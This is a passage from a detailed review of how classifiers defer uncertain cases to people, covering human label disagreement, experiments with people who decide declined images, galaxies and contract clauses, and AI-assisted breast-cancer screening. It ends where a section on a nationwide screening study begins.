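A picture counts as dividing people in the 50.4% figure if even one of its roughly 51 votes differs from the rest. One such vote gives an entropy of only 0.042 and may be a misclick. Peterson and colleagues showed each worker an obvious picture after every 20 others and excluded only those who got more than a quarter of these checks wrong, so some careless workers probably remained.

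Suppose that some pictures are clear to everyone, but each vote on them has a 1% chance of being a slip. Then 60% of the clear pictures (0.99^51) would get a unanimous vote. In the data, 35.7% of all pictures did. If all of these were clear, clear pictures would make up 60% of the collection (35.7/60), and slips alone would have divided people on 40% of the clear pictures, or 24% of the collection. The table repeats the calculation for other slip rates.

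| Chance of a slip per vote | Clear pictures with a stray vote | Largest share of all pictures divided by slips alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23% | 10% |
| 1% | 40% | 24% |
| 2% | 64% | 64% |

Some of the disagreement among people in CIFAR-10H must come from the pictures rather than from slips. Uniform slips at a rate of 2% could account for all of the 64.4% of pictures on which people disagreed, but they would give an average entropy of about 0.04, and the actual average is 0.075. Random slips would also be unrelated to what the models do, yet all eight models agreed on 93% of the pictures with unanimous votes and only 78% of the others.

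A rate of 1% is compatible with these figures. At that rate, up to 22 of the 50.4 percentage points could be slips, since the models agree on about 93% of clear pictures.

Stricter definitions of disagreement reduce the figure further. Collins and colleagues selected the 886 pictures with the highest entropy as the hardest in CIFAR-10H, and they cite an earlier estimate that about 30% of the pictures caused high disagreement. If people disagree only on that 30%, and the models agree on at most 78% of those pictures, then the pictures on which people disagree but the models agree make up at most about 23% of the total. If only the 886 count, the share is at most 9%.

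The FER+ figure is less sensitive to slips because each face has at most ten votes. By the same calculation, a 2% slip rate would account for at most six of the 33.5 points, although the true rate for faces may be higher. Because the number of votes affects these figures, researchers should compare collections using the same number of votes per image. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) equalizes the votes within CIFAR-10H-style data by drawing 20 at random for each image before computing the entropy. With 20 votes and a 2% slip rate, a third of clear pictures would have a stray vote, instead of almost two thirds.

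### Why other studies found weaker or stronger links

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, tested six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty on three collections. Five of the six gave weak but statistically significant Pearson correlations with human uncertainty, of 0.21 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.30 to 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with added visual noise. The paper's conclusion that there is "no clear correlation" understates these results. The sixth method, with correlations of 0.06 and 0.02, was designed to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which reflects what the model lacks in training data. Mendes and colleagues assume that people disagree about everyday objects mainly because the picture is unclear. If so, epistemic uncertainty may have little to do with human disagreement.

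On the third collection, CIFAR-N, no method reached a correlation of 0.01. According to *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), the ten-class version has only three labels per picture, so the entropy of a picture's labels can take only three values. The workers also favoured some classes over similar ones, such as "automobile" over "truck". Noisy votes weaken a correlation but don't usually remove it, so there may be another cause.

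Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, found much stronger links. They used images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and had about six people per image answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. They then trained small networks on either the majority label or *soft labels*, which preserve how the votes divide. For example, a digit that seven people read as a 1 and three as a 7 would get a label of 0.7 for "1" and 0.3 for "7". The Spearman correlation between a network's confidence and the share of people who were unsure had a magnitude of 0.34 to 0.47 with majority labels and 0.62 to 0.71 with soft labels.

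Riedler and colleagues studied language models that can also read images. They paired each of 225 sentences with a text and a photograph of the same scene. The same five people judged whether each sentence followed from the text, and later whether it followed from the photograph. The researchers compared the uncertainty of 13 models with two measures of human uncertainty, the entropy of the votes and people's lack of confidence in their answers. Across both measures, the median correlation was 0.235 with text and 0.147 with photographs.

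The table gives the strength of each correlation, leaving out its sign.

| Study | Cases | Human votes per case | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and Pakrashi | CIFAR-10H | about 51 | 0.24–0.35 |
| Singh and Pakrashi | FER+ faces | up to 10 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-10H | about 51 | 0.06–0.24 |
| Mendes and colleagues | ImageNet-16H | 4 to 6 | 0.02–0.35 |
| Pavlovic and colleagues | Digits, majority labels | about 6 | 0.34–0.47 |
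| Pavlovic and colleagues | Digits, soft labels | about 6 | 0.62–0.71 |
| Riedler and colleagues | Sentences and texts | 5 | 0.235 (median) |
| Riedler and colleagues | Sentences and photographs | 5 | 0.147 (median) |

The choice of correlation measure probably explains little. Two of the studies tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10H, and the correlation was 0.28 with Spearman's measure and 0.22 with Pearson's.

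The mix of cases matters more. Most CIFAR-10H pictures have few dissenting votes, so their ranking depends partly on chance. A model can't predict that part of the ranking, however well it recognises ambiguous pictures. Disagreement varies much more among the faces, and Pavlovic and colleagues deliberately chose digits from across the range of difficulty. Both make a strong correlation easier to obtain.

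Training labels have a separate effect. When Pavlovic and colleagues changed only the labels between their two sets of networks, the correlation rose by 0.23 to 0.35. Part of the reason may be that they recorded the networks' confidence during the last five passes through the training data, when the networks had already learned from labels that reflected human disagreement about those digits. The correlation might be weaker on new digits. They also measured confidence in the correct digit, but in deployment only the model's confidence in its own answer is available.

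Human measures of uncertainty do not match each other perfectly either. When Collins and colleagues had roughly six people per picture state probabilities for the CIFAR-10 classes, the entropy of their answers correlated at only 0.60 with the entropy of the CIFAR-10H votes. Most of the pictures in their sample were hard, so the figure may differ for the whole collection. Still, a model with a correlation of 0.35 is closer to the achievable maximum than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

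Errors can be related to human disagreement even when uncertainty is only weakly correlated with it. Riedler and colleagues found that models were most accurate where the five people agreed or nearly agreed. Of the face images that divided both people and models, 36% got a wrong answer from most of the eight models, compared with 9% of those that divided only people.

### Contract clauses that a model got wrong

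Giving people the cases that a model got wrong and checking their answers is a more direct test of how hard those cases are for people than measuring human disagreement. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with confidentiality agreements. The participants, who had degrees in administration and law and worked in legal functions, had to decide whether a contract supports a statement, contradicts it or doesn't mention the matter. The researchers warned them that the model had probably made a mistake and showed them either the words or the training examples that had most influenced its answer.

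The experts' F1 score was 34.2%, while guessing at random among three equally common answers would give about 33%. The F1 score combines the share of a class's cases that a reader finds with the share of her answers for that class that are right. In a preliminary check on two ordinary statements, all five participants answered correctly for a short contract and four did for a long one.

This result suggests that the model's errors are also hard for experts, but it rests on 73 answers from 43 people, and many of the reference labels were doubtful. After five participants objected to the feedback, one of the researchers rechecked 29 answers and changed the reference label for 11. On those 29, the experts' score rose from 34.9% to 79.4%, and the model's rose from zero to 27.3%, so some of its supposed errors had been correct.

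The revised figure may overstate the experts' accuracy, because the researcher changed a label only after reading the participant's reasoning and agreeing with it, and nobody else repeated the check. Their true accuracy on these clauses is therefore uncertain, and the study does not support concluding either that they were close to guessing or that they found the clauses easy.

Any study that selects a model's errors will tend to collect faulty labels. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans have the wrong label, and the model reads all 20 correctly but misreads 80 others. The model would appear to make 100 errors, so faulty labels would make up 2% of all scans but 20% of the selected ones. A doctor who read every selected scan perfectly would score only 80%.

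The clauses also differ from those a working system would decline, because Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used the reference answers to select clauses the model had got wrong. They found no relation between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and the best system they trained to predict its errors found only 30% of them. The experts answered 34.2% of the selected clauses correctly, so the researchers estimated that experts would raise overall performance from 88.7% to 92.6% if a system could identify every error.

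### Easy cases declined, disputed cases accepted

The two kinds of difficulty match imperfectly, which affects both the cases people receive and those they never see. Some declined cases are easy for people. In Singh and Pakrashi's data, people were unanimous on 15% of the CIFAR-10H pictures that divided the models and on 12% of the faces that did. Unanimity is a strict test with 51 votes, since a single slip breaks it. If each vote had a 1% chance of being a slip, the 255 unanimous pictures would imply about 425 that were clear to people, or 26% of those that divided the models. In the screening programme, easy scans like these would take up a doctor's time, but she would probably read them correctly, as a typist would read the 4 that the digit reader had cut in two.

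How often a case is hard for both people and the model depends on the task. In the camera-trap experiment described in the next section, people and the model erred on the same images. Irreducible noise in the information they share would also make a case hard for both.

The opposite mismatch occurs when a model confidently answers a case that people would dispute. A confidence threshold accepts such a case, so people get no chance to object. The harm depends on what makes an answer right. For the 5,044 CIFAR-10H pictures on which people disagreed but the models did not, most of the models were wrong about only eight. Each picture shows a definite object, and the models recognised it better than some people did. Sending these pictures to a person would have added work and probably errors.

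Singh and Pakrashi reply that nobody knows the right answers when a system is in use, so the models' accuracy cannot justify ignoring human disagreement. But developers can measure that accuracy on a labelled sample, as they do to set a threshold. Their concern is stronger for tasks like FER+, where the reference answer is itself a majority vote. If six people see sadness in a face and four see a neutral expression, a model that predicts "sadness" is counted as correct even though four of the ten people disagree. Selective risk does not reflect this disagreement, even when it is measured perfectly.

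### Predicting human disagreement

Developers can instead train a model to predict disagreement directly. Raghu and colleagues did so with a separate network that learned which retinal photographs would divide doctors. Another approach is to train the classifier itself on soft labels. For each image, the training loss is

−Σ (share of people who chose class i) · log(model's output for class i)

The training loss is smallest when the network's outputs equal the shares of people who chose each label. If seven people choose "surprise" and three choose "fear", the best outputs are 0.7 and 0.3. With a majority label, the targets would be 1 and 0, and the network would learn nothing from the three votes for "fear".

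Peterson and colleagues trained eight types of network on CIFAR-10H in this way. The networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. They also matched the distribution of human answers more closely, and their average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. Mendes and colleagues found that soft labels raised the correlation with human uncertainty from 0.22 to 0.34 on CIFAR-10H and from 0.34 to 0.47 on ImageNet-16H. On CIFAR-N it rose only to 0.09.

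Collecting several votes can also correct wrong labels, which could explain part of such improvements. Pavlovic and colleagues separated this effect from that of soft labels by deriving both the majority labels and the soft labels from the same votes. On the MNIST digits that divided people, soft labels raised accuracy by one to five percentage points. For one network, they also cut the average distance between its outputs and the human votes from 1.66 to 0.67, where zero is a perfect match. On digits that everyone read the same way, the distance hardly changed.

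Soft labels produced by another model were not an adequate substitute for people's votes. The researchers also used artificial digits, made by blending two digits and labeled this way. People preferred a different digit from the original label on about a third of these images. The confidence of networks trained on the artificial labels was almost unrelated to human uncertainty, with a correlation of about 0.1.

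Collecting 50 votes per image is expensive, but fewer answers may be enough if each is more detailed. Collins and colleagues asked each person for the most likely class and its probability, an optional second choice, and any impossible classes. Networks trained on about six of these answers per image performed about as well as networks trained on 51 ordinary votes per image, though each answer took longer to give.

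Developers need to check how much disagreement a model predicts as well as where it predicts it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) measures the two separately in tests of language models. Suppose 10%, 30% and 50% of people dispute three comments, and a model predicts 1%, 3% and 5%. The predictions correlate perfectly with the actual shares, but a rule that sends a comment to a person when the predicted share exceeds 20% would send none of them.

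Knowing that people are likely to disagree about a case isn't enough to determine who should decide it. Singh and Pakrashi would send disputed images to experts. When the model's predicted error is the same, Raghu and colleagues' triage score makes disputed cases more likely to go to the model, since disagreement among doctors suggests that a single doctor is more likely to be wrong. If the question has a definite answer, as with a retinal disease, the comparative rule favours whoever is more likely to find it, which may be the model. But where the answer depends on people's judgement, as with the expression on a face, a confident model or a single reviewer gives only one of several defensible answers, so such cases may need several people.

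## Experiments with people who decide the declined cases

Most of the figures for human accuracy in the previous sections come from labels that people gave without knowing a model was involved. Researchers who train systems to defer usually reuse such labels, which assumes that people would answer the same way after a model has passed them a case. But people may try harder on a case if they know a model declined it, or follow the model's answer if they can see it. A few experiments have tested this by giving people cases that a model had declined.

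### Declined camera-trap pictures

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, used photographs from camera traps in the Serengeti, which take a picture when something moves nearby. About seven in ten are empty because wind or heat set off the camera. The task is to decide whether a picture contains an animal, which may be far away, camouflaged or partly out of view. A group of models gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, and the system passes the picture to a person if the score lies between two limits. Bondi and colleagues chose the limits by trying many pairs and comparing how accurate the models and people would be together, using labels that volunteers had already given.

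On the pictures the researchers used to choose the limits, a single volunteer was right 96.1% of the time and the models 97.2%. Always picking the correct answer when either was right would have raised this to 99.4%. With the chosen limits, the system declines about 1% of pictures. It declined 1,297 of about 150,000 test pictures, of which 694 were empty and 603 contained an animal. The models were right on 97.8% of the accepted pictures and 57.7% of the declined ones, compared with 53.5% for calling every declined picture empty.

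Bondi and colleagues estimated that the system would reduce a month's reviewing from 302 hours, or ten seconds for each of 109,000 pictures, to about 3. But they also estimated that an easy picture takes only about one second. In that case, reviewing everything would take about 33 hours, and the declined pictures, which are 1% of the total, would take up about 9% of that time.

The researchers selected 80 declined pictures for the experiment. The models had classified half of them correctly and half incorrectly, and each half contained equal numbers of animal and empty pictures. This selection fixed the models' accuracy on the set at 50%, so a higher human score doesn't prove that people are better than the models on declined pictures in general.

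The 198 participants, recruited online, were briefly trained and practised on ten pictures with the models' help, which was wrong on one of them. Each participant then judged all 80 pictures: 20 with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both. Nobody told them that the models had declined every picture. The figures marked as calculated come from averages that Bondi and colleagues give for pairs of conditions.

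| Message shown with the picture | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The model deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56.5% (calculated) |
| Both | about 59% (calculated) |

Telling people that the model had deferred made them more accurate, and showing them its prediction made them less accurate. Both effects were statistically significant.

Many of the pictures that were hard for the models were also hard for people. Without seeing the prediction, people were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the models got right, but on only 50.5% of those that the models got wrong, which is no better than chance.

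These two figures make it possible to estimate how people would do on all the declined pictures, of which the models got 57.7% right:

0.577 × 66.3% + 0.423 × 50.5% = 59.6%

This is about two points better than the models, instead of the eight or more suggested by the balanced set. By the team identities, a two-point advantage on 1% of the pictures raises overall accuracy by about 0.02 points. The expected gain would be about twenty times as large if we assumed that people would be right on 96.1% of the declined pictures, which was the volunteers' average accuracy.

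Difficulty may not account for the whole drop from 96% to 60%. The participants had less practice than the volunteers who had labelled the original pictures. Some reference labels may also have been wrong. The volunteers sometimes labelled three successive pictures together, so a picture could be labelled with an animal that had already left the frame. Bondi and colleagues found three such errors in a random sample of 400 training pictures. These errors are rare overall but, as in the study of contract clauses, probably more common among the pictures where the models disagreed with the reference label.

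Bondi and colleagues suggest that the deferral message made people concentrate harder, but they didn't record how long people took. The message may instead have made people more willing to report an animal they were unsure about. The volunteers made most of their mistakes on pictures that contained animals, so this would also have raised accuracy in a set where half the pictures had one.

It is unclear how long the benefit would last in practice. In the experiment, the message appeared on some pictures and not on others. A reviewer who works only on declined pictures would see it every time and might stop noticing it.

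Bondi and colleagues don't expect the messages to have the same effects for other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. Two experts who worked with Serengeti pictures took the same test, and both did better when they knew that the model had deferred. The effects of the messages combined somewhat differently for them than for the other participants.

### Why seeing the prediction made people less accurate

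Showing the prediction raised the share of people who agreed with the models by an average of 8 percentage points, with an increase of 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own answer and 4.5 points when they were confident. The models were right on half the pictures in the set. Showing the prediction by itself raised people's accuracy by 5.1 points on those pictures but lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, on the other half, so the gain did not offset the loss.

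Bondi and colleagues explain this by noting that when the models were right, most people gave the same answer anyway, so the prediction had fewer answers to change. The figures support this. On the pictures that the models got right, about 34% of answers were wrong without any message, and showing the prediction reduced that by 5.1 points, or 15%. On the pictures that the models got wrong, about 51% of answers were right without any message, and showing the prediction lowered that by 8.7 points, or 17%. People who disagreed with the models were therefore about equally likely to switch to the predicted answer whether it was right or wrong.

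The net effect depends on how often the model is right on the cases it declines. If that share is s, and the two effects stay the same, showing the prediction changes accuracy by

5.1 · s − 8.7 · (1 − s)

percentage points. The result is zero when s is 0.63. On the 80 chosen pictures, s was 0.5 and the loss was 1.8 points. On all the declined pictures, with s at 0.577, the loss would have been only about 0.7 points, so the balanced selection made the prediction look more harmful than it would be in use.

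Showing people the classifier's prediction would help if it were right on more than 63% of the declined cases. Some systems are that accurate, such as Garris and Wilson's digit reader, which would have been right on 76% of the digits it declined when it declined a fifth of them. The 63% is specific to these people and pictures, but a developer could calculate the figure for another system from a small trial.

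### Delegated images that people found easier

In another experiment, people did much better on the images that a model passed to them than on images chosen at random. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 196 people to sort photographs of everyday objects into 16 classes. Added visual noise made the photographs hard for both people and the model. One group received 20 images that the model had passed on, and knew this. Another group received images from the same set but thought they were just labelling pictures. A control group received 20 images chosen at random from the whole test set.

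The informed group was right on 84.5% of the images, the uninformed group on 83.7% and the control group on 67.1%. The model alone would have been right on 60% of the images it left to people and on 75.8% of the whole test set. Combining the model's answers on the images it kept with the informed group's answers on the rest gave a team accuracy of 80.0%, higher than that of the people or the model alone.

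This seems to conflict with the camera-trap results, possibly because the two systems chose differently which cases to pass to people. Bondi and colleagues' system used only the models' score. Hemmer and colleagues' system, following Raghu and colleagues, compared separate confidence scores for the model and the person, and passed on an image only if the person's score was higher. The network that predicted the person's score was trained on only about 720 images, each with one human answer.

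We can use the team identities to calculate how hard the images were for people and for the model. The team scored 4.2 points higher than the model, and people scored 24.5 points higher than the model on the images they received, so the model must have passed about 4.2/24.5 = 17% of the images to people. The other calculated figures follow from the averages.

| | Images the model kept (83%) | Images it passed on (17%) | All images |
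|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 79% (calculated) | 60% | 75.8% |
| People's accuracy | 64% (calculated) | 84.5% | 67.1% |

Hemmer and colleagues write that delegation improved people's performance, but the control group saw different images. The images that the model delegated were harder than average for the model and easier than average for people. People who weren't told about the delegation did just as well as those who were, so the improvement came from the choice of images, not from a change in how people worked.

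The comparison between those two groups tests whether it helps people to know that a model has passed them a case. The difference was 0.8 points and not statistically significant. But with about 65 people in each group, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the study can't rule out an effect as large as the 3.5 points that Bondi and colleagues found.

Participants who received delegated images were also more satisfied with the task, rating it 3.65 and 3.62 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.35 in the control group. They were more confident in their ability, at 5.3 and 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.6. In a statistical analysis, this confidence accounted for all of the difference in satisfaction and part of the difference in accuracy. Hemmer and colleagues conclude that delegation made people more confident, and that confidence improved their performance. But they measured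 confidence after the task, when people who had been given easier images had good reason to feel capable. The results are equally consistent with the easier images having raised both accuracy and confidence.

People in this experiment received cases that suited them. A system that chooses cases only by the model's uncertainty may give people mostly cases that they also find hard, and by the same reasoning they might feel less capable and less satisfied. Hemmer and colleagues didn't test this. They note that specialists might react differently from the untrained participants, for instance by wanting more control over their work or more explanation of the model's choices.

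### Helping people with the cases a model declines

In *Learning to Guide Human Decision Makers with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Banerjee, Teso and colleagues object to dividing cases between person and model. They argue that this is unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as medical diagnosis, because the person gets no help with the declined cases, which are typically among the hardest, and may accept the model's decisions on the others without checking them.

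As an alternative, they propose *learning to guide*, in which the person decides every case and the model describes what is relevant to the decision. For a chest X-ray, it might point out visible signs of disease without giving a diagnosis. Their method starts with a model that writes reports from images. They collect ratings of how well people decide with a given piece of guidance, train another network to predict these ratings, and adjust the first model to produce text with higher predicted ratings.

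The objection depends on how the system chooses its cases. It applies much more to the camera-trap pictures, on which people were right only about 60% of the time, than to Hemmer and colleagues' images, on which people needed little help. Guidance can also mislead people, as the models' predictions did in the Serengeti experiment. And because the person still decides every case, learning to guide loses most of the time savings a hospital would get from letting the model handle routine scans. Banerjee and colleagues accept that their method demands more of people, but argue that existing forms of deferral aren't safe enough for such work. In their tests on chest X-rays, they estimated how useful the guidance was from the second network's predictions, so the estimates depend on that network's accuracy.

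A system can also keep the division of cases and offer help only on the declined ones. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, call this *guided deferral*. Their system uses a language model to read reports of spinal MRI scans and decide whether each of three kinds of narrowing is present at each of six levels of the spine. When the system is uncertain, it passes the question to a person, along with the best reason for a diagnosis, the best reason against, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the report describes a narrowed opening that presses on a nerve but does not name the disorder. The guidance sets out both facts and gives a probability of 60%.

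In a pilot study, 20 researchers with biomedical backgrounds, none of them specialists in spinal disorders, answered the 30 questions out of 540 that the model was least certain about. They gave their own answer first, and if it differed from the model's, they saw the guidance and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate, and on average they did better with guidance than the model did alone. How often they changed their answer depended on whether the model was right, which suggests that they weren't just following it.

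Each question had only two possible answers, so whenever a participant disagreed with the model, exactly one of them was right. Suppose a participant disagrees with the model on 10 of the 30 questions, and the model is right on 6 of those 10. If she changes her answer on 4 of those 6 and on 1 of the other 4, she gains four correct answers and loses one, which raises her accuracy by ten percentage points. If she and the model make the same mistake, she never sees guidance and the mistake stands. Such shared mistakes may be common on declined cases, since people and models often get the same cases wrong.

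The pilot doesn't show how much the written reasons contributed. Participants who saw them also learned that the model disagreed, which might have been enough to make them reconsider. Testing this would require a group that saw only the model's answer. The order may also have mattered, since people in the pilot answered before seeing the model's answer, whereas Bondi and colleagues displayed the prediction next to the picture. Neither study compared the two orders.

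### Rare classes among declined cases

Declined cases can also differ from the rest in how often each class occurs. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured this with three methods from earlier sections: a threshold on the model's confidence, a comparison of separate confidence scores for model and person, and the joint training loss that Mozannar and others proposed in 2023. They began with chest X-rays, where only 3.2% of the training images showed the condition they were looking for, pneumothorax, or air trapped around a lung.

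At 90% coverage, the threshold on confidence deferred 48.3% of the images with pneumothorax, the separate scores deferred 46.0% and joint training deferred 38.1%. Random selection would have deferred about 10%. The rates were probably higher because the model was trained on few examples of the disease and was therefore less confident about it.

Most of the deferred images still showed no disease. Suppose that 3.2% of 1,000 new X-rays, or 32, show pneumothorax, and that the model declines 100. Between 12 and 15 of the declined images would show the disease. Even if the model declined all 32, they would make up less than a third of the declined images. Deferral makes the disease about four or five times as common among the images a doctor reads as in the full set, so the mix of classes is more even.

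The reverse can happen when a class is rare in the training data but common in use. Pesenti and colleagues created this situation by removing examples of one class from the training sets of three other collections. The table shows how that class's share of the declined cases changed at 90% coverage.

| Method | Galaxies, two classes | Tweets, three classes | CIFAR-10H, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
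| Threshold on confidence | 53.2% to 91.2% | 47.4% to 91.9% | 6.8% to 27.3% |
| Separate confidence scores | 45.9% to 67.4% | 50.2% to 89.8% | 6.5% to 33.0% |
| Joint training | 51.3% to 89.7% | 47.2% to 92.5% | 5.6% to 29.9% |

If enough examples are removed, nine out of ten of the cases a person receives could belong to the same class. Something similar might happen if a clinic where most patients are ill used a model trained mostly on scans of healthy people.

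### What happens when most of the cases are alike

Pesenti and colleagues tested how such a mix affects people by having 226 participants classify galaxies. A smooth galaxy fades gradually from its centre, while a non-smooth one has visible structure such as spiral arms. The participants learned that a model had declined all 150 images in their set. They saw six examples of each class and practised on four images, but received no feedback and were not told how common each class would be. One group received 90% smooth galaxies, another 90% non-smooth galaxies and a third equal numbers of each.

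The researchers chose images that a deferral method had declined, but first removed poor images, galaxies seen edge-on and any image on which fewer than 60% of earlier volunteers had agreed. The participants therefore never saw the most disputed images, which a system in actual use would have passed to them.

In the table, the figures marked as calculated follow from each group's overall accuracy and its mix of galaxies.

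| Mix of galaxies | Accuracy on smooth galaxies | Accuracy on non-smooth galaxies | Accuracy on all images shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| Half and half | 72% | 78% (calculated) | 75% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | 65% (calculated) | 66% |

Each group with an uneven mix did worse on its more common class than the balanced group did. People who saw mostly smooth galaxies misclassified about 51 of the 135 smooth galaxies, whereas the balanced group's error rate would have produced about 38 errors. They did better than the balanced group on the non-smooth galaxies, but there were only 15 of those, so they made only about one fewer error.

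In the main analysis, the overall effect of the mix was not statistically significant (p = 0.74), even though the two uneven groups were right about ten points less often. This analysis gives the two classes equal weight, however common each was, which makes the three groups' averages nearly equal at 74%, 75% and 72%. Accuracy on the cases people actually received would matter more to a programme affected by the errors. In a further analysis that left out the class of the image, the groups differed significantly (p = 0.007).

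Accuracy was steady over the three blocks of 50 images, so fatigue and practice probably don't explain the result. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that the *test-taker's effect* does. Researchers have studied this effect mainly in multiple-choice exams, where students expect the correct answers to be spread over the options. After several answers of "B" in a row, a student may doubt herself and choose something else. A person who has called ten galaxies smooth might likewise decide that a non-smooth one is due.

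To look for this effect, Pesenti and colleagues examined each answer that differed from the participant's previous one. In both uneven groups, these answers were less likely to be right after a longer run of identical answers. The balanced group didn't show this pattern. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory and inconclusive.

The analysis of runs also can't show that the test-taker's effect occurred, because the same pattern would appear if people judged every galaxy independently of the ones before it. Based on the accuracies in the table, "smooth" answers in the group that saw 90% smooth galaxies were right about 98% of the time, and "non-smooth" answers only about 20% of the time. After a run of one, a participant may be changing in either direction, but a run of ten is nearly always a run of "smooth", so the change is to "non-smooth" and is usually wrong. If all answers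 were independent, changes would be right 64% of the time after a run of one, 43% after a run of five and 27% after a run of ten. In the balanced group, the two answers are about equally reliable, so the length of the run would hardly matter.

But the mix did change how people judged the images. In the mostly smooth group, 90% of the galaxies were smooth, and participants called 57% of the galaxies smooth. They would have called 67% smooth if they had judged each class as the balanced group did. The researchers suggest that they may have expected a more even split. Or they may have judged each galaxy by comparison with the others, so that faint structure stood out more when most of the galaxies had none. Telling some participants the true mix could help to separate these explanations.

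### The opposite effect in visual search

Studies of visual search have found errors in the other direction. People in these studies look for a target in a cluttered image, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. When targets are rare, people miss a larger share of them. Pesenti and colleagues say this *prevalence effect* occurs when no more than about 10% of images contain a target. They cite 2005 laboratory experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, and 2013 work by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe that found the effect in breast cancer screening. Later tests also found it among newly trained airport screeners.

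In visual search, people make more mistakes on the rare class, while the galaxy participants made more mistakes on the common one. One possible explanation is that searchers have to decide when to stop looking. They stop sooner on empty images when targets are rare, so they can miss a target they never looked at. The galaxy participants couldn't miss a galaxy this way, because it was in the middle of the picture.

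People's expectations may also matter. Airport screeners and radiologists know from their work that most bags and scans are harmless. The galaxy participants had no such experience, and seeing six examples of each class may have led them to expect the classes to be equally common. No experiment has varied these features one at a time on declined cases, so both explanations are tentative.

The two kinds of error also affect overall accuracy differently. Suppose an image looks equally consistent with either class. In an even mix, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, but if 90% of the images are smooth, "smooth" has a 90% chance. A person who wants to make the fewest mistakes should therefore lean towards the common class when in doubt. Searchers who expect few targets lean this way, missing more of the rare class but raising fewer false alarms. The galaxy participants leaned the other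 way, which increased their total errors.

The two effects would lead doctors to make different errors on the chest X-rays. If doctors behave like the galaxy participants, they will raise too many false alarms, because 85% to 88% of the declined images show no pneumothorax. If they behave like searchers, they will miss some of the disease, but perhaps less than if they read every image, because it appears in 12% to 15% of the declined images, compared with about 3% of all images. Cancer screening could benefit similarly if cancer is more common among the scans that a model leaves to radiologists. However, the declined images that show disease are probably harder to read than the ones the model accepts.

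Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that the declined cases may include more of one class than another. This might have helped the galaxy participants, but it could also cause the prevalence effect. A doctor who learns that most of her declined scans are healthy may call more of the doubtful ones healthy, and so miss more disease even as her overall accuracy rises. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, a participant who called every image smooth would have been right 90% of the time, compared with the group's actual 65%, but would have missed every non-smooth galaxy.

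## Deployed systems: what medical screening shows

Most of the people in the experiments above had no professional training in the task. Breast cancer screening provides evidence from working radiologists and hundreds of thousands of women.

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). If either sees something suspicious, several radiologists discuss the case at a *consensus conference* and decide whether to *recall* the woman for further tests. Fewer than one in 100 women screened has cancer, so radiologists spend most of their reading time on healthy women. In this section, a "scan" means all the images from one examination.

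### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, proposed *decision referral*, in which a model scores each scan between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looks. The model labels scans below a lower threshold normal and scans above an upper threshold suspicious. It abstains on scans that score between the two, and a radiologist decides. Having two thresholds lets a screening programme choose separately how many missed cancers and how many false alarms it will tolerate from the model.

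The researchers used 1,193,197 scans from eight German screening sites. In their main configuration, they set the lower threshold so that 97% of the cancers in a validation sample scored above it, and the upper threshold so that 98% of the healthy scans scored below it. They then tested the model on 82,851 scans from two sites that had supplied no training data, weighting the results to match the mix of cases in the screening programme.

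| | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model deciding every scan | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The model was less accurate than a radiologist when it had to decide every scan, but the two together were more accurate than either alone. In the combination, the model labelled 63% of scans normal, and a radiologist would not need to read those. By the team identities, all of the gain over the radiologist alone came from the scans the model decided. The gain depended on the thresholds. With a looser lower threshold and a stricter upper one, the model labelled 73.8% of scans normal, but the combination found 86.8% of cancers, slightly fewer than the radiologist alone.

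These results come from a simulation. Leibig and colleagues took the radiologists' decisions from old records and assumed that radiologists would accept every label the model gave. The only cancers in the test were ones the screening programme had detected. Because the two original readers had together found all of these, the study could show an improvement only over a single reader. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

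Leibig and colleagues note that cancer is about as common among the referred scans as in the whole population. This is because the model removes both the clearly normal and the clearly suspicious scans. If the 2% false-alarm rate from the validation sample held at the new sites, the model referred about 35% of scans, which would contain about 35% of the cancers. Only about 3% of cancers score below the lower threshold, so more than 60% would be among the scans the model labelled suspicious. Radiologists who received only the referred scans would therefore see few of the most obvious cancers.

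### The PRAIM study

Radiologists in the German programme later used a version of this software in their daily work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two of the paper's authors worked for Vara.

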